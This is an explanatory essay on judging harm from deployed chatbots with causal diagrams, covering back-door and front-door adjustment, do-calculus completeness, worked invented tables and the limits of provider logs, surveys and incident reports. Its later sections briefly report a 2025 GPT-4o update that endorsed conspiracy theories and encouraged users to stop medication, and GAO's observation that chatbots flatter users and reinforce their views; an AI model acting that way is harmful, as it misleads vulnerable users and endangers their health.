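# Causal diagrams that cannot be verified as evidence of harm from deployed AI

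## From usage data to a harm estimate by way of a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Researchers also call it a causal graph. Another name is directed acyclic graph (DAG), because every arrow has a direction and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the mathematics of these diagrams in the 1990s. Given a diagram, an analyst can work out whether non-experimental data are enough to calculate the effect of an action and, if so, which formula to use. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999), which Pearl wrote with Sander Greenland and James Robins, introduced epidemiologists to the method as a way of deciding which variables to measure and control.

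The method might also help judge AI systems that people already use. Providers of these systems hold usage data, which record who used a system, when, how much and for what, and researchers gather similar records by survey. Mental health is one area where authorities do not yet know whether these systems cause harm. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 briefing, *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for this purpose, and GAO listed possible harm and unproven effectiveness among the open problems.

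### Observing a level of use and setting it

Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard surveyed 1,500 people aged 18 to 24 and found that 34% had turned to a chatbot for psychological support. Those who did so most often had more symptoms of depression and anxiety than those who never did. The headline of Libertad Digital's *El peligro de usar ChatGPT como psicólogo* (2026), a Spanish news report on the survey, made a causal claim, that ChatGPT "agrava" (aggravates) depression in the young. But the survey would have found the same association if depressed young people had sought out chatbots. Jon-Patrick Allem, who led the study, gave a reason to think many do when he said in the same report that stigma, the cost of therapy and poor access to care push people towards the digital option.

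Pearl's notation distinguishes the two readings. Suppose X is how much a person uses a chatbot and Y is whether that person has a depressive episode. P(y|x) is the probability of an episode among people who happen to use the chatbot at level x, while P(y|do(x)) is the probability of an episode if somebody set everyone's use to level x. A survey measures the first probability, but a headline claim that chatbot use aggravates depression is about the second.

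No amount of data closes this gap by itself. Pearl (2009) pointed out in *Causal inference in statistics* that a person who knew the complete joint distribution of diseases and symptoms still could not deduce from it whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Probability theory has no rule for how a distribution changes when someone intervenes, so that information has to come from causal assumptions.

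Both quantities appear in a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice, an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation, and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Because mode was randomised, comparing the voice groups with the text group estimates a difference between two do-quantities. Participants chose how long they chatted, however, and their daily averages ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. Those who chatted longer were lonelier at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for initial loneliness. Fang and colleagues put this result under a heading that daily usage "impacts" loneliness, which is more than the design supports, because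 chat length was not randomised. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show the effect of using one compared with not using one.

### Arrows, missing arrows and three kinds of variable

Each diagram represents a set of equations, one per variable. In a small diagram for chatbots, a person's use depends on prior distress and unlisted background factors. Whether the person has an episode depends on use, prior distress and other background factors. The analyst need not know the form of either equation. The operation do(heavy use) replaces the equation for use with the value "heavy" for everyone and leaves the equation for episodes unchanged. In the diagram, this erases every arrow that points into use. The operation assumes that people whom someone else has made into heavy users respond to the chatbot as they would have if they had chosen heavy use themselves.

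The strong claims in a causal diagram are its missing arrows. An arrow allows for an influence and leaves its size, which may be zero, to be estimated from the data, while a missing arrow rules the influence out in advance. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) calls these omissions "negative causal assertions" and illustrates them with a study of how soil fumigants affect oat yields. That diagram has no arrow from the eelworms present before fumigation to the yield, because the investigator believes that those worms can affect the oats only through conditions after treatment. In the chatbot diagram, the missing arrow from use to prior distress means that use did not cause the distress. The absence of any other variable with arrows into both use and episodes means that they have no other common cause. This second omission is easy to overlook because nothing in the diagram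 marks it. Under the definition in *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017), a causal DAG must contain every shared cause of the variables in it.

A confounder is a variable that affects both use and the outcome. If distress leads people to use chatbots and also causes depressive episodes, then use and episodes will be correlated even if use has no effect on episodes. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people with similar levels of distress, but only if the data include distress. If they don't, distress is an unmeasured confounder.

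A mediator is a variable on the causal path from use to outcome. Suppose that heavy use reduces sleep and that lost sleep brings on episodes. An analyst who compares only people with equal sleep then removes part of the harm from the estimate. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, warn medical researchers about this mistake and advise them to draw the diagram first and adjust only for variables measured before the treatment began. Fang and colleagues did not follow this rule in their main analysis. They compared voice with text at equal daily minutes, although the voice versions had lengthened the chats, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Their comparison therefore leaves out any effect the voices had on people by keeping them talking longer.

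A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and adjusting for it creates an association between its causes where none existed. In Greenland and Pearl's example, A and B are unrelated traits, each scored 1 or 0, and C is their sum. Among people with C equal to 1, everyone has exactly one of the two traits, so anyone who knows A also knows B. The daily minutes in the chatbot trial may be a collider as well as a mediator. Suppose that a bad month made some participants chat longer and also left them lonelier. Because voice by itself tended to lengthen chats, a text user who reached six minutes a day is more likely to have been having a bad month than a voice user who did. Comparing the two at equal minutes would then make text look worse for loneliness than it is. Fang and colleagues did find text users lonelier at equal minutes, but it is unknown whether this bias accounts for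 any of the difference.

Selection into a study also acts like a collider. If heavy use and low mood each make people more likely to answer a survey about chatbots, selection alone can create an association between use and mood among the respondents. Pearl therefore advises great caution with the common habit of adjusting for every background measurement in the data.

### An invented table and its adjustment

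The following numbers are invented. A regulator has records on 10,000 adults, 2,000 of whom had prior distress. Heavy chatbot users include 1,200 of those with prior distress and 1,600 of the other 8,000. Depressive episodes occur in 30% of those with prior distress and 5% of the rest, regardless of how much they use the chatbot.

| Group (invented data) | People | Depressive episodes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
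| Prior distress, heavy use | 1,200 | 360 | 30% |
| Prior distress, light use | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| No prior distress, heavy use | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| No prior distress, light use | 6,400 | 320 | 5% |
| All heavy users | 2,800 | 440 | 15.7% |
| All light users | 7,200 | 560 | 7.8% |

Heavy users have twice the risk of light users, a crude gap of 7.9 percentage points. But heavy and light users with the same level of prior distress have the same risk. The crude gap arises because 43% of heavy users had prior distress, compared with 11% of light users. A regulator who treated the crude gap as the effect of heavy use would expect to prevent about 222 episodes by getting the 2,800 heavy users to become light users.

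Suppose that the distress came before the use, and that the diagram has three arrows: from distress to use, from distress to episodes and from use to episodes. Writing z for the level of distress, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x|z) × P(y|x,z)

The middle factor describes how people come to their level of use. An intervention on use replaces that process, so the factor goes, and the other two stay. Adding up over the levels of distress gives the back-door adjustment formula:

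P(y|do(x)) = sum over z of P(y|x,z) × P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability P(y|x) is the same sum with P(z|x) in place of P(z). It weights the risks by how common distress is among people at that level of use, while the adjusted version uses how common it is in the whole population. In the invented data, 20% of the population had prior distress, so the risk under do(heavy use) is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 10%. The sum for do(light use) has the same numbers, so that risk is also 10%. The estimated effect of heavy use is therefore zero, and the estimated number of preventable episodes falls from 222 to zero.

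The formula holds for any set of variables Z that meets Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that no member of Z be downstream of X and that Z block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path unless the variable is a collider. A collider already blocks the path, and adjusting for it or for one of its effects removes that block. In the invented example, the only back-door path runs from use back to distress and then to episodes, and adjusting for distress blocks it.

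If every direct cause of chatbot use in the diagram has been recorded, adjusting for those causes is enough, however many other things cause depression. This helps a regulator, who then needs to know only what leads people to use a chatbot heavily. That list is still long, but it is shorter than the list of causes of depression.

When no recorded set of variables meets the criterion, a formula can sometimes be derived another way. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2006) proves that, in the standard version of the problem, any such formula can be derived with Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x).

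### Identifying an effect and estimating it

The zero in the example depends on the table describing the population exactly. Pearl calls an effect identified when the stated diagram and the full distribution of the available data are compatible with only one value of it. Identification therefore concerns what someone could calculate with unlimited records, while estimation starts from the records that exist.

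A random sample of 100 of these invented adults would contain about twelve distressed heavy users and eight distressed light users. One extra episode would raise the risk in the first group by more than eight percentage points and in the second by more than twelve, and both changes are larger than the crude gap that prompted the inquiry. Real adjustments also involve far more than one yes-or-no variable. Twenty such variables divide a population into over a million types of person, so a dataset of 10,000 records would have no one of nearly every type. The formula uses the risk for each type at each level of use, so it requires positivity, which means that every type of person has some chance of each level of use. If every distressed adult had used the chatbot heavily, the table would contain no distressed light users, and the sum for light use would be missing a term.

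Analysts fill such gaps with a statistical model, using data from similar people and adding assumptions about how smoothly risk varies between them. Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021) argue in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* that observational studies cannot avoid these extra assumptions. Even when the data include every confounder, if one of them is continuous, no sample size is large enough to guarantee that an estimator will be accurate for every population the diagram allows.

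Sampling error tends to shrink as records accumulate, but an error in the diagram does not, so a provider with a hundred million users can compute a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Better estimation techniques do not help either. Pearl points out that propensity scores, which summarise how likely each person was to receive the treatment, are an efficient way to compute the adjustment formula but do not fix a set of variables that fails the back-door criterion. If heavy use had caused the distress in the invented table, rather than distress causing heavy use, distress would be a mediator, and the same adjustment would have removed the harm that heavy use caused through distress.

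Pearl wrote that the purpose of his 1995 paper was to find out whether a given set of assumptions is enough to calculate an effect. He left it to people who know the subject to judge whether those assumptions, and therefore the diagram, are right. In 2009 he added that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. Tjandra and colleagues say the same of the assumption that no unmeasured confounder exists, and they recommend that researchers treat causal results from observational health data as hypotheses for later trials.

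*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) nevertheless proposes building regulation on stated diagrams. Lenders and similar institutions would commit to a published diagram before deployment, with each arrow marked as a permissible or impermissible influence on decisions. Auditors would then compute the share of decisions that would change if a trait such as gender acted only through the impermissible routes. The paper tests this on simulated credit applicants, using data built to include direct discrimination by gender. With the correct diagram, the measured harm rate was 0.430. Omitting the single arrow for that discrimination lowered the measured rate to 0.012, well under the paper's compliance threshold of 0.05, although the discrimination was still in the data.

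In a simulation, the researchers know which arrow is missing from the diagram because they removed it. A regulator with usage logs from a chatbot doesn't know this. The invented table gives 222 preventable episodes when read directly and none when adjusted for distress. Which answer is right depends on whether distress or chatbot use came first, and on what other causes were involved. What may a regulator conclude about harm when nobody can check the diagram behind the estimate?

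## What the completeness theorem proves

A regulator who cannot check a diagram can still find out exactly what follows from it. Pearl's 1995 paper gave three rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about data, but left open whether those rules were enough. In 2006 two teams independently proved that they are. Their proofs use algorithms that take a diagram showing which variables are recorded and which are hidden, then either return a formula for the effect or establish that the recorded variables cannot determine it.

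### The three rules

Each rule allows one change to an expression if a separation condition holds in an altered copy of the diagram. A set of variables separates two other sets if it blocks every path between them, where "blocks" has the same meaning as in the back-door criterion. Below, X, Y, Z and W are any non-overlapping sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

Rule 1 adds or drops an observation:

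P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w)

The condition is that X and W separate Y from Z in the diagram once the arrows into X are removed. An analyst may ignore the observed value of Z if it adds no information about Y once W is known and somebody has set X.

Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w)

Here X and W must separate Y from Z in the diagram after the arrows into X and out of Z are removed. Every remaining path from Z to Y starts with an arrow into Z, so it is a back-door path. If X and W block all of these paths, the outcomes of people who happen to have Z at some level show what setting Z to that level would do.

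Rule 3 adds or drops an action:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w)

This time X and W must separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and Z. The arrows into a member of Z stay, however, if a chain of arrows leads from that member to W. This means an analyst may ignore the setting of Z if it has no open route to Y.

The adjustment formula for the invented example follows from two of these rules. Splitting the target by level of distress, z, gives:

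P(y|do(x)) = sum over z of P(y|do(x), z) × P(z|do(x))

Rule 3 turns P(z|do(x)) into P(z). No chain of arrows leads from use to distress, so setting use does not change distress. Rule 2 turns P(y|do(x), z) into P(y|x, z), because once the arrow out of use is removed, the only path between use and episodes runs through distress, which the expression already conditions on. The result is the back-door formula, which contains no do-operator.

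Huang and Valtorta showed that Rule 1 is redundant, because whenever its condition holds, Rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and Rule 3 can then drop the action.

The hard part is finding the right sequence of rules. Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect*, note that the rules give no direct indication of whether an effect is identifiable. An analyst who has tried a hundred sequences without success therefore cannot conclude that the effect is unidentifiable, because another sequence might work.

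### Splitting the problem by hidden causes

A double-headed arrow between use and episodes is shorthand for a hidden variable with arrows into both. A c-component (short for "confounded component") consists of a recorded variable and every other recorded variable that can be reached from it along double-headed arrows. A variable with no double-headed arrow is a c-component by itself.

Suppose that heavy use shortens sleep, short sleep brings on episodes, and unrecorded distress affects both use and episodes. The diagram has an arrow from use to sleep, an arrow from sleep to episodes, and a double-headed arrow between use and episodes. One of its c-components contains only sleep, and the other contains use and episodes.

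In 2002 Jin Tian and Pearl found that the joint distribution of the recorded variables splits into one factor per c-component. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, call this the decisive step towards an algorithm. Each factor gives the probabilities for its group if somebody set every variable outside the group, and the data always determine it. With x for use, z for sleep and y for episodes, the split is:

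P(x, z, y) = P(z|x) × [P(x) × P(y|x, z)]

P(z|x) is the factor for sleep. The bracketed term is the factor for use and episodes, and it describes how the two would vary together if somebody set everyone's sleep. We can compute this factor from the data even though nobody recorded distress.

The algorithm takes the diagram, the treatment, the outcome and the joint distribution of the recorded variables as input. Huang and Valtorta's version, slightly condensed, is as follows.

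1. Take the treatment out of the diagram. Keep the outcome and every variable from which a chain of arrows still leads to the outcome.
2. Divide the variables that remain into c-components. The effect is the product of their factors, summed over every remaining variable except the outcome. Work on each of these small groups in turn.
3. Put the treatment back and find the c-component of the full diagram that contains the small group. Compute its factor from the data.
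4. From this larger group, discard each variable that has no chain of arrows, inside the group, leading to the small group. If only the small group is left, sum the factor over the discarded variables and return it. If other variables are left and none could be discarded, stop and report failure. Otherwise find the c-component of the remaining variables that contains the small group, compute its factor, and repeat this step.

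If any small group fails, the effect is not identified. The ID algorithm, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl's seven-line version, gives the same results, and Tikka and Karvanen's software package implements it. Lodato and colleagues point out that every test in the algorithm depends only on the diagram, the treatment and the outcome, and that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the diagram. A regulator could therefore run the algorithm before asking a provider for any records.

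### The theorem and its conditions

The completeness theorem applies to any causal diagram, with or without hidden variables, and any two non-overlapping sets of recorded variables X and Y. If P(y|do(x)) is identified from the joint distribution of the recorded variables, then some finite sequence of do-calculus rules and ordinary probability operations turns it into an expression without a do. *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) proved this, and Huang and Valtorta proved it separately the same year.

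Pearl had already proved the converse in 1995, that any effect the rules reduce to such an expression is identified. The new proofs showed that the rules can reproduce every step of the algorithm. They also showed that whenever the algorithm fails, two sets of equations exist that fit the diagram and produce the same data but have different effects.

The theorem's conditions all matter for usage data. The analyst must know the diagram, including which pairs of variables have hidden common causes and which do not. The data must give the full joint distribution of the recorded variables, which requires unlimited records with every variable measured on the same people. Estimating from finite samples is a separate problem, as is working with data that arrive in separate pieces. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirmed the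 2006 result under a formal definition of completeness but showed that it does not extend to arbitrary collections of partial data.

The third condition is a stronger form of positivity than the adjustment formula requires. Under Huang and Valtorta's definition, every combination of values of the recorded variables must have a probability above zero.

The last condition is that the analyst assumes nothing about the form of the equations. Pearl gave an example of what a further assumption can do. Suppose that a variable Z affects use, shares no hidden cause with episodes, and affects episodes only through use. A randomly sent invitation to try a chatbot might qualify. If the outcome changes by the same amount with each extra unit of use, the analyst can calculate that amount from two regression slopes. Without that assumption, the effect is not identified. A failure therefore means that the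 data and the diagram are not enough by themselves, but a researcher willing to assume more may still get an answer.

*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) extended completeness to effects within a subgroup, such as P(y|do(x), z) for people observed to have the value z. It also showed that restricting the question to a subgroup can make identification possible or impossible, giving one diagram in which only the effect given z is identified and another in which only the overall effect is.

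### A formula that works without the confounder

The sleep diagram shows what the algorithm can add to ordinary adjustment. Nobody has recorded distress, so no set of recorded variables meets the back-door criterion. With use taken out, sleep and episodes remain, and each is a group by itself because the double-headed arrow linked episodes to use. The factor for sleep is P(z|x). Episodes belong to the larger group that includes use, with the factor P(x) × P(y|x, z). Inside that larger group no arrow leads from use to episodes, because the only route runs through sleep, which is not a member. The algorithm can therefore discard use by summing over it. The result is Pearl's front-door formula:

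P(y|do(x)) = sum over z of P(z|x) × [sum over x' of P(y|x', z) × P(x')]

In this formula, x is the level of use that somebody sets, while x' runs over the levels that people choose for themselves. It combines the effect of use on sleep with the effect of sleep on episodes, adjusting the second effect for use. Pearl illustrated it with smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where an unrecorded gene might cause both the craving for nicotine and the cancer.

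A chatbot study would have to meet three conditions to use front-door adjustment. First, heavy use must affect episodes only through the recorded mediator. If the mediator is sleep, the chatbot cannot also cause episodes through bad advice or by putting people off therapy. Second, use and sleep must have no unblocked common cause. Third, sleep and episodes must have no unblocked common cause, except causes that affect sleep only through use. Distress probably violates the last two conditions, since distressed people often sleep badly whether or not they use a chatbot.

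The invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 60% of the adults with prior distress and 10% of the others sleep badly, whatever their use, and that episodes still depend only on distress. An analyst who has records of sleep but not of distress sees these numbers:

| Group (invented data) | People | Depressive episodes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, short sleep | 880 | 224 | 25.5% |
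| Heavy use, normal sleep | 1,920 | 216 | 11.3% |
| Light use, short sleep | 1,120 | 176 | 15.7% |
| Light use, normal sleep | 6,080 | 384 | 6.3% |

Heavy users make up 28% of the population. Averaged over levels of use, the risk is 0.28 × 25.5% + 0.72 × 15.7%, or 18.4%, with short sleep and 7.7% with normal sleep. Short sleep affects 31.4% of heavy users and 15.6% of light users. The front-door formula therefore gives a risk of 11.1% under do(heavy use) and 9.4% under do(light use). The apparent effect of 1.7 percentage points would mean about 48 preventable episodes among the 2,800 heavy users, but the true number is zero.

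The arithmetic is right, and the four rows fit the front-door diagram as well as they would if it were true. But the diagram wrongly omits the arrow from distress to sleep. If the analyst adds it, distress becomes a hidden cause of all three recorded variables and the algorithm fails.

### One table, two effects

If the regulator also lacks the sleep records, it knows only each person's level of use and whether that person had an episode. The diagram has an arrow from use to episodes and a double-headed arrow between them.

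When the algorithm removes use, only episodes remain. The larger group contains both use and episodes, with an arrow from use to episodes. The algorithm cannot discard use, so it reports failure. Two invented models show why no other method would succeed. In both, 20% of people have a hidden trait, and 60% of those with the trait and 20% of those without it are heavy users.

| Invented data | Model A | Model B |
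|---|---|---|
| Risk: trait, heavy use | 30% | 15.7% |
| Risk: trait, light use | 30% | 7.8% |
| Risk: no trait, heavy use | 5% | 15.7% |
| Risk: no trait, light use | 5% | 7.8% |
| Recorded episodes, heavy users | 440 of 2,800 | 440 of 2,800 |
| Recorded episodes, light users | 560 of 7,200 | 560 of 7,200 |
| Risk if everyone used heavily | 10% | 15.7% |
| Risk if everyone used lightly | 10% | 7.8% |
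| Effect of heavy use | 0 points | 7.9 points |

Model A is the original example, where the trait is distress. In Model B, the trait leads people to heavy use but has no influence on episodes, and heavy use causes all the harm. Both models fit the diagram, because an arrow allows for an effect of zero. Their recorded data are identical, so any method that uses only those data must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one.

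Shpitser and Pearl's proof constructs such a pair of models for every effect that the algorithm cannot identify. Whenever the algorithm fails, the diagram contains a structure they call a hedge. A hedge consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other, with hidden common causes connecting the members of each group. Only the larger group contains a treatment. The arrows in both groups lead to the same end points, which are the outcome or causes of it. In the two-variable example, the larger group is use and episodes, and the smaller is episodes alone.

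The original paper also gave a criterion for reading failure directly off the diagram, under which an effect is unidentified if the diagram contains a hedge for any subset of the treatments and outcomes in question. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) shows that this criterion is wrong, using a small diagram in which the data determine the effect of setting two treatments together but not the effect of setting one of them alone. Because the diagram contains a hedge for the single treatment, the joint effect is wrongly classed as unidentified. The corrected criterion counts only a hedge for the exact effect in question.

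The algorithm needed no correction and remains complete. The old criterion erred on the side of caution, since it could classify an answerable question as unanswerable, but not the reverse. With a single treatment, such as level of chatbot use, the two criteria agree. Still, a false statement about identification stood for 17 years in one of the papers that established completeness, so a regulator has reason to run the algorithm instead of judging a complicated diagram by eye.

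### What a failure is good for

When a diagram may omit causes, the algorithm's failure is more dependable than a formula. Pearl pointed out that adding an arrow to a diagram can prevent identification but can never create it. If the algorithm fails on the regulator's diagram, and the diagram's only error is that it omits some causes, the algorithm would fail on the true diagram too. A formula can be wrong because of a missing arrow, as in the example of distress and sleep. The regulator can therefore reject a provider's claim that usage logs have shown a chatbot to be harmless if the algorithm fails on the provider's own diagram, without settling which further causes exist. The provider would have to defend a diagram with fewer arrows, make a further assumption about the equations, or collect more data.

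The diagram can help decide which data to collect. Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should We Measure Next?*, give an algorithm that finds every place in a diagram where one new measurement would make an unidentified effect identified. The new variable can either record the common causes that a double-headed arrow represents, replacing that arrow, or record the mediators along an ordinary arrow, splitting it in two. The measurement makes the effect identified exactly when the arrow it replaces or splits belongs to every hedge for the effect. Both options work in the two-variable chatbot diagram. Recording the common causes of use and episodes leads to the back-door formula, and recording the mediators leads to the front-door formula.

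One new measurement is less often enough in larger diagrams. Väänänen and colleagues checked more than 469 million unidentified cases, covering every diagram with two to six recorded variables in which all the variables lead to the outcome. One new measurement was enough in 92.3% of cases with three variables, 80.7% with four, 67.8% with five and 55.2% with six. At six variables, 31.0% of all cases could be solved only by recording mediators and 9.1% only by recording common causes, so a regulator who considers only confounders would miss many solutions.

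These percentages count every possible diagram equally, and nobody knows how often each kind occurs in studies of AI use. The "one measurement" may also be several, because the new variable can stand for a whole list of causes or mediators. It must capture everything the old arrow stood for and share no hidden cause with any other variable. Recording distress would fix the chatbot study only if distress accounted for the entire hidden link between use and episodes.

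Väänänen and colleagues also describe cases in which no single addition can work. Suppose heavy use leads to episodes both through lost sleep and through less contact with friends. Night shifts affect both use and sleep, and a recent move to a new city affects both use and contact with friends, but neither was recorded. Each of these hidden causes creates its own hedge, and no arrow belongs to both hedges. A regulator with this diagram would know before commissioning a survey that one extra measurement of this kind would not be enough.

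### Assumptions that critics can see

The completeness theorem does not show whether the diagram is true. Pearl called this the basic limitation of his methods, but argued that a diagram at least makes the assumptions "precise and explicit, so they can be isolated for deliberation or experimentation".

On his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, Pearl compares his framework with that of the statistician Donald Rubin, which uses the outcomes each person would have under each treatment. Pearl considers the two logically equivalent, since a theorem or an assumption in one can be translated into the other. But he argues that assumptions can be easier to judge in one equivalent framework than in another, just as polar and Cartesian coordinates are equivalent but not equally convenient for finding the area of a square. In Rubin's terms, the adjusted estimate in the invented example assumes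 that, among people with equal distress, use is independent of the outcomes they would have at each level of use. A psychiatrist might find that hard to assess, but could say a good deal about whether anything besides distress leads people both to heavy chatbot use and to depression.

This is an advantage in a regulatory dispute. A table of regression results may depend on the same assumption without showing it. With a diagram, a critic can add a missing cause and rerun the algorithm to see whether the formula still holds. The two sides then argue about a particular arrow, which further research might settle, rather than about whose estimate looks more reasonable.

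But writing an assumption down does not mean that anyone has examined it. A diagram with 20 recorded variables has 190 pairs, and for each pair the analyst has to decide whether to leave out an arrow and whether to leave out a hidden common cause. A reviewer therefore has as many as 380 decisions to check, and the ones most likely to be wrong involve variables that nobody thought of. In a comment printed with Pearl's 1995 paper, the statisticians D. R. Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that epidemiologists are wisely cautious about calling a risk factor a cause, precisely because of doubt about unobserved common causes. If a provider publishes a diagram with no double-headed arrow between use and depression, and a critic adds one, the algorithm will correctly return a formula for the provider's diagram and a failure for the critic's.

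## What AI usage data record and what they leave out

Whichever diagram is right, applying its formula requires data on every variable in the formula. In the chatbot example, a regulator would need data on level of use, prior distress and later depressive episodes for the same people. Each of the usual data sources lacks part of this.

| Source | Who controls it | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
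| Provider logs | The provider | Diagnoses, earlier health, use of rival systems, people who never used the product |
| Published figures | The provider, which also chooses the definitions | Any link between one person's use, background and outcome |
| Surveys | Researchers and public bodies | Exact use, model version, content of the chats |
| Donated chat histories | Researchers, with the users' consent | People unwilling to donate, chats on other accounts or systems |
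| Incident reports | Database operators, or whoever collects the complaints | The number of people who used the system without an incident |

### From full logs to single incidents

A provider's complete logs would show a regulator when each person chatted, for how long, with which model and about what, but not whether that person had been depressed before opening the account, unless they mentioned it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studies its own logs with a system called Clio. Clio sorts chat transcripts into clusters and has Claude label them, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. This can uncover uses nobody thought to look for, but only from what people typed.

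Outsiders mostly see summaries of usage data. The best-known figures on mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users more than once. OpenAI also warned that later figures may not be comparable because its methods will change. Anthropic's estimate is a share of conversations rather than users. According to Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek things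 like emotional support or companionship.

These percentages may help a health service plan for demand, but they cannot show an effect. In the invented example, someone with only these percentages would know that 1,000 of 10,000 adults had an episode, but not which adults had used the chatbot heavily or had prior distress.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, has the same gap. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% chatted for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work, but many chats end within any given five minutes, and the reported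 figures include no comparable group that saw no reminder.

Surveys can ask about health and can reach people who never use a chatbot, but they are weak at measuring use. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents in an English survey had turned to chatbots for mental health support. GAO's figure for young Americans is nearly one-fifth. The two figures differ in country, age group and wording, so they cannot show on their own how much of the gap is real. Answers about time spent also give little information about what happened in that time. Megan Wood, who works on a long-running health study of children in Bradford, makes this complaint about social media research in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026), a report by a British taskforce.

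Some researchers therefore ask people to donate their chats. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) links the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada to their scores on the PHQ-8, a standard eight-question scale of depressive symptoms. These data come closer than the other sources to those required for the chatbot diagram, because the survey measures depression separately from what people told the chatbot. But a score from one survey does not show whether the depression came before or after the heavy use.

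Incident reports work best for finding harms that nobody expected. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained online that it was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later. Dai and colleagues use the episode to argue for a permanent system of individual reports, similar to the one that US health agencies run for vaccines. They explain that today's incident databases cannot serve this purpose because most entries are news events about any AI system, so a reader can count stories by type and severity but cannot work out how often a particular chatbot fails. Undramatic failures that affect few people may also never surface, because a complaint has to be striking to spread on social media. Mandatory reporting would add cases, but calculating a risk also requires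 the number of people who used the system and came to no harm.

### "Use" is more than one treatment

Even if a regulator had all these sources, the expression do(heavy use) would still need a definite meaning. Statisticians call the assumption behind it consistency, meaning that heavy use has the same result whether people choose it or somebody sets it. The assumption fails if "heavy use" covers several treatments with different effects.

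A count of minutes does not distinguish three hours of homework help from three hours of confiding in a chatbot at night. Settings matter too. GAO notes that chatbots tend to flatter users and reinforce their views, and that reducing this takes custom settings or prompts from users and several kinds of adjustment by companies. The model also changes. In October 2025 OpenAI tested an update of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations. By OpenAI's automated scoring, 92% of the responses met its standards, up from 27% for the version released on 15 August. Those conversations are much harder than typical ones, and the standards concern the chatbot's behaviour, not users' health. Still, people who confided in ChatGPT in September did not receive the same treatment as those who did so in November.

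Whether pooled logs overstate or understate harm depends on which model version the regulator cares about. Suppose that heavy use of an old model raises the risk of an episode by eight percentage points, that heavy use of its replacement does not raise it, and that a year of logs contains equal numbers of heavy users of each. A perfect analysis of the pooled logs would give an increase of four points. That is too high for the replacement, which people are now using, and too low for the old model, which the company has withdrawn.

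An analyst can record the model version, purpose and settings and analyze each combination separately. But every split leaves fewer people in each group, and if a company moves all its users to a new model on the same day, there are no users of the old model to compare them with over the same period. By the time there is enough data, the estimate may describe a product that no longer exists.

### Outcomes that a classifier reads from the chat

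Provider logs record the text of conversations, not users' depressive episodes. A classifier, usually another language model, infers from that text whether a user may be in trouble. OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning therefore counts people who wrote certain things, whether or not they attempted suicide. It leaves out anyone who had a plan but never mentioned it to the chatbot, and it may include people who were writing fiction.

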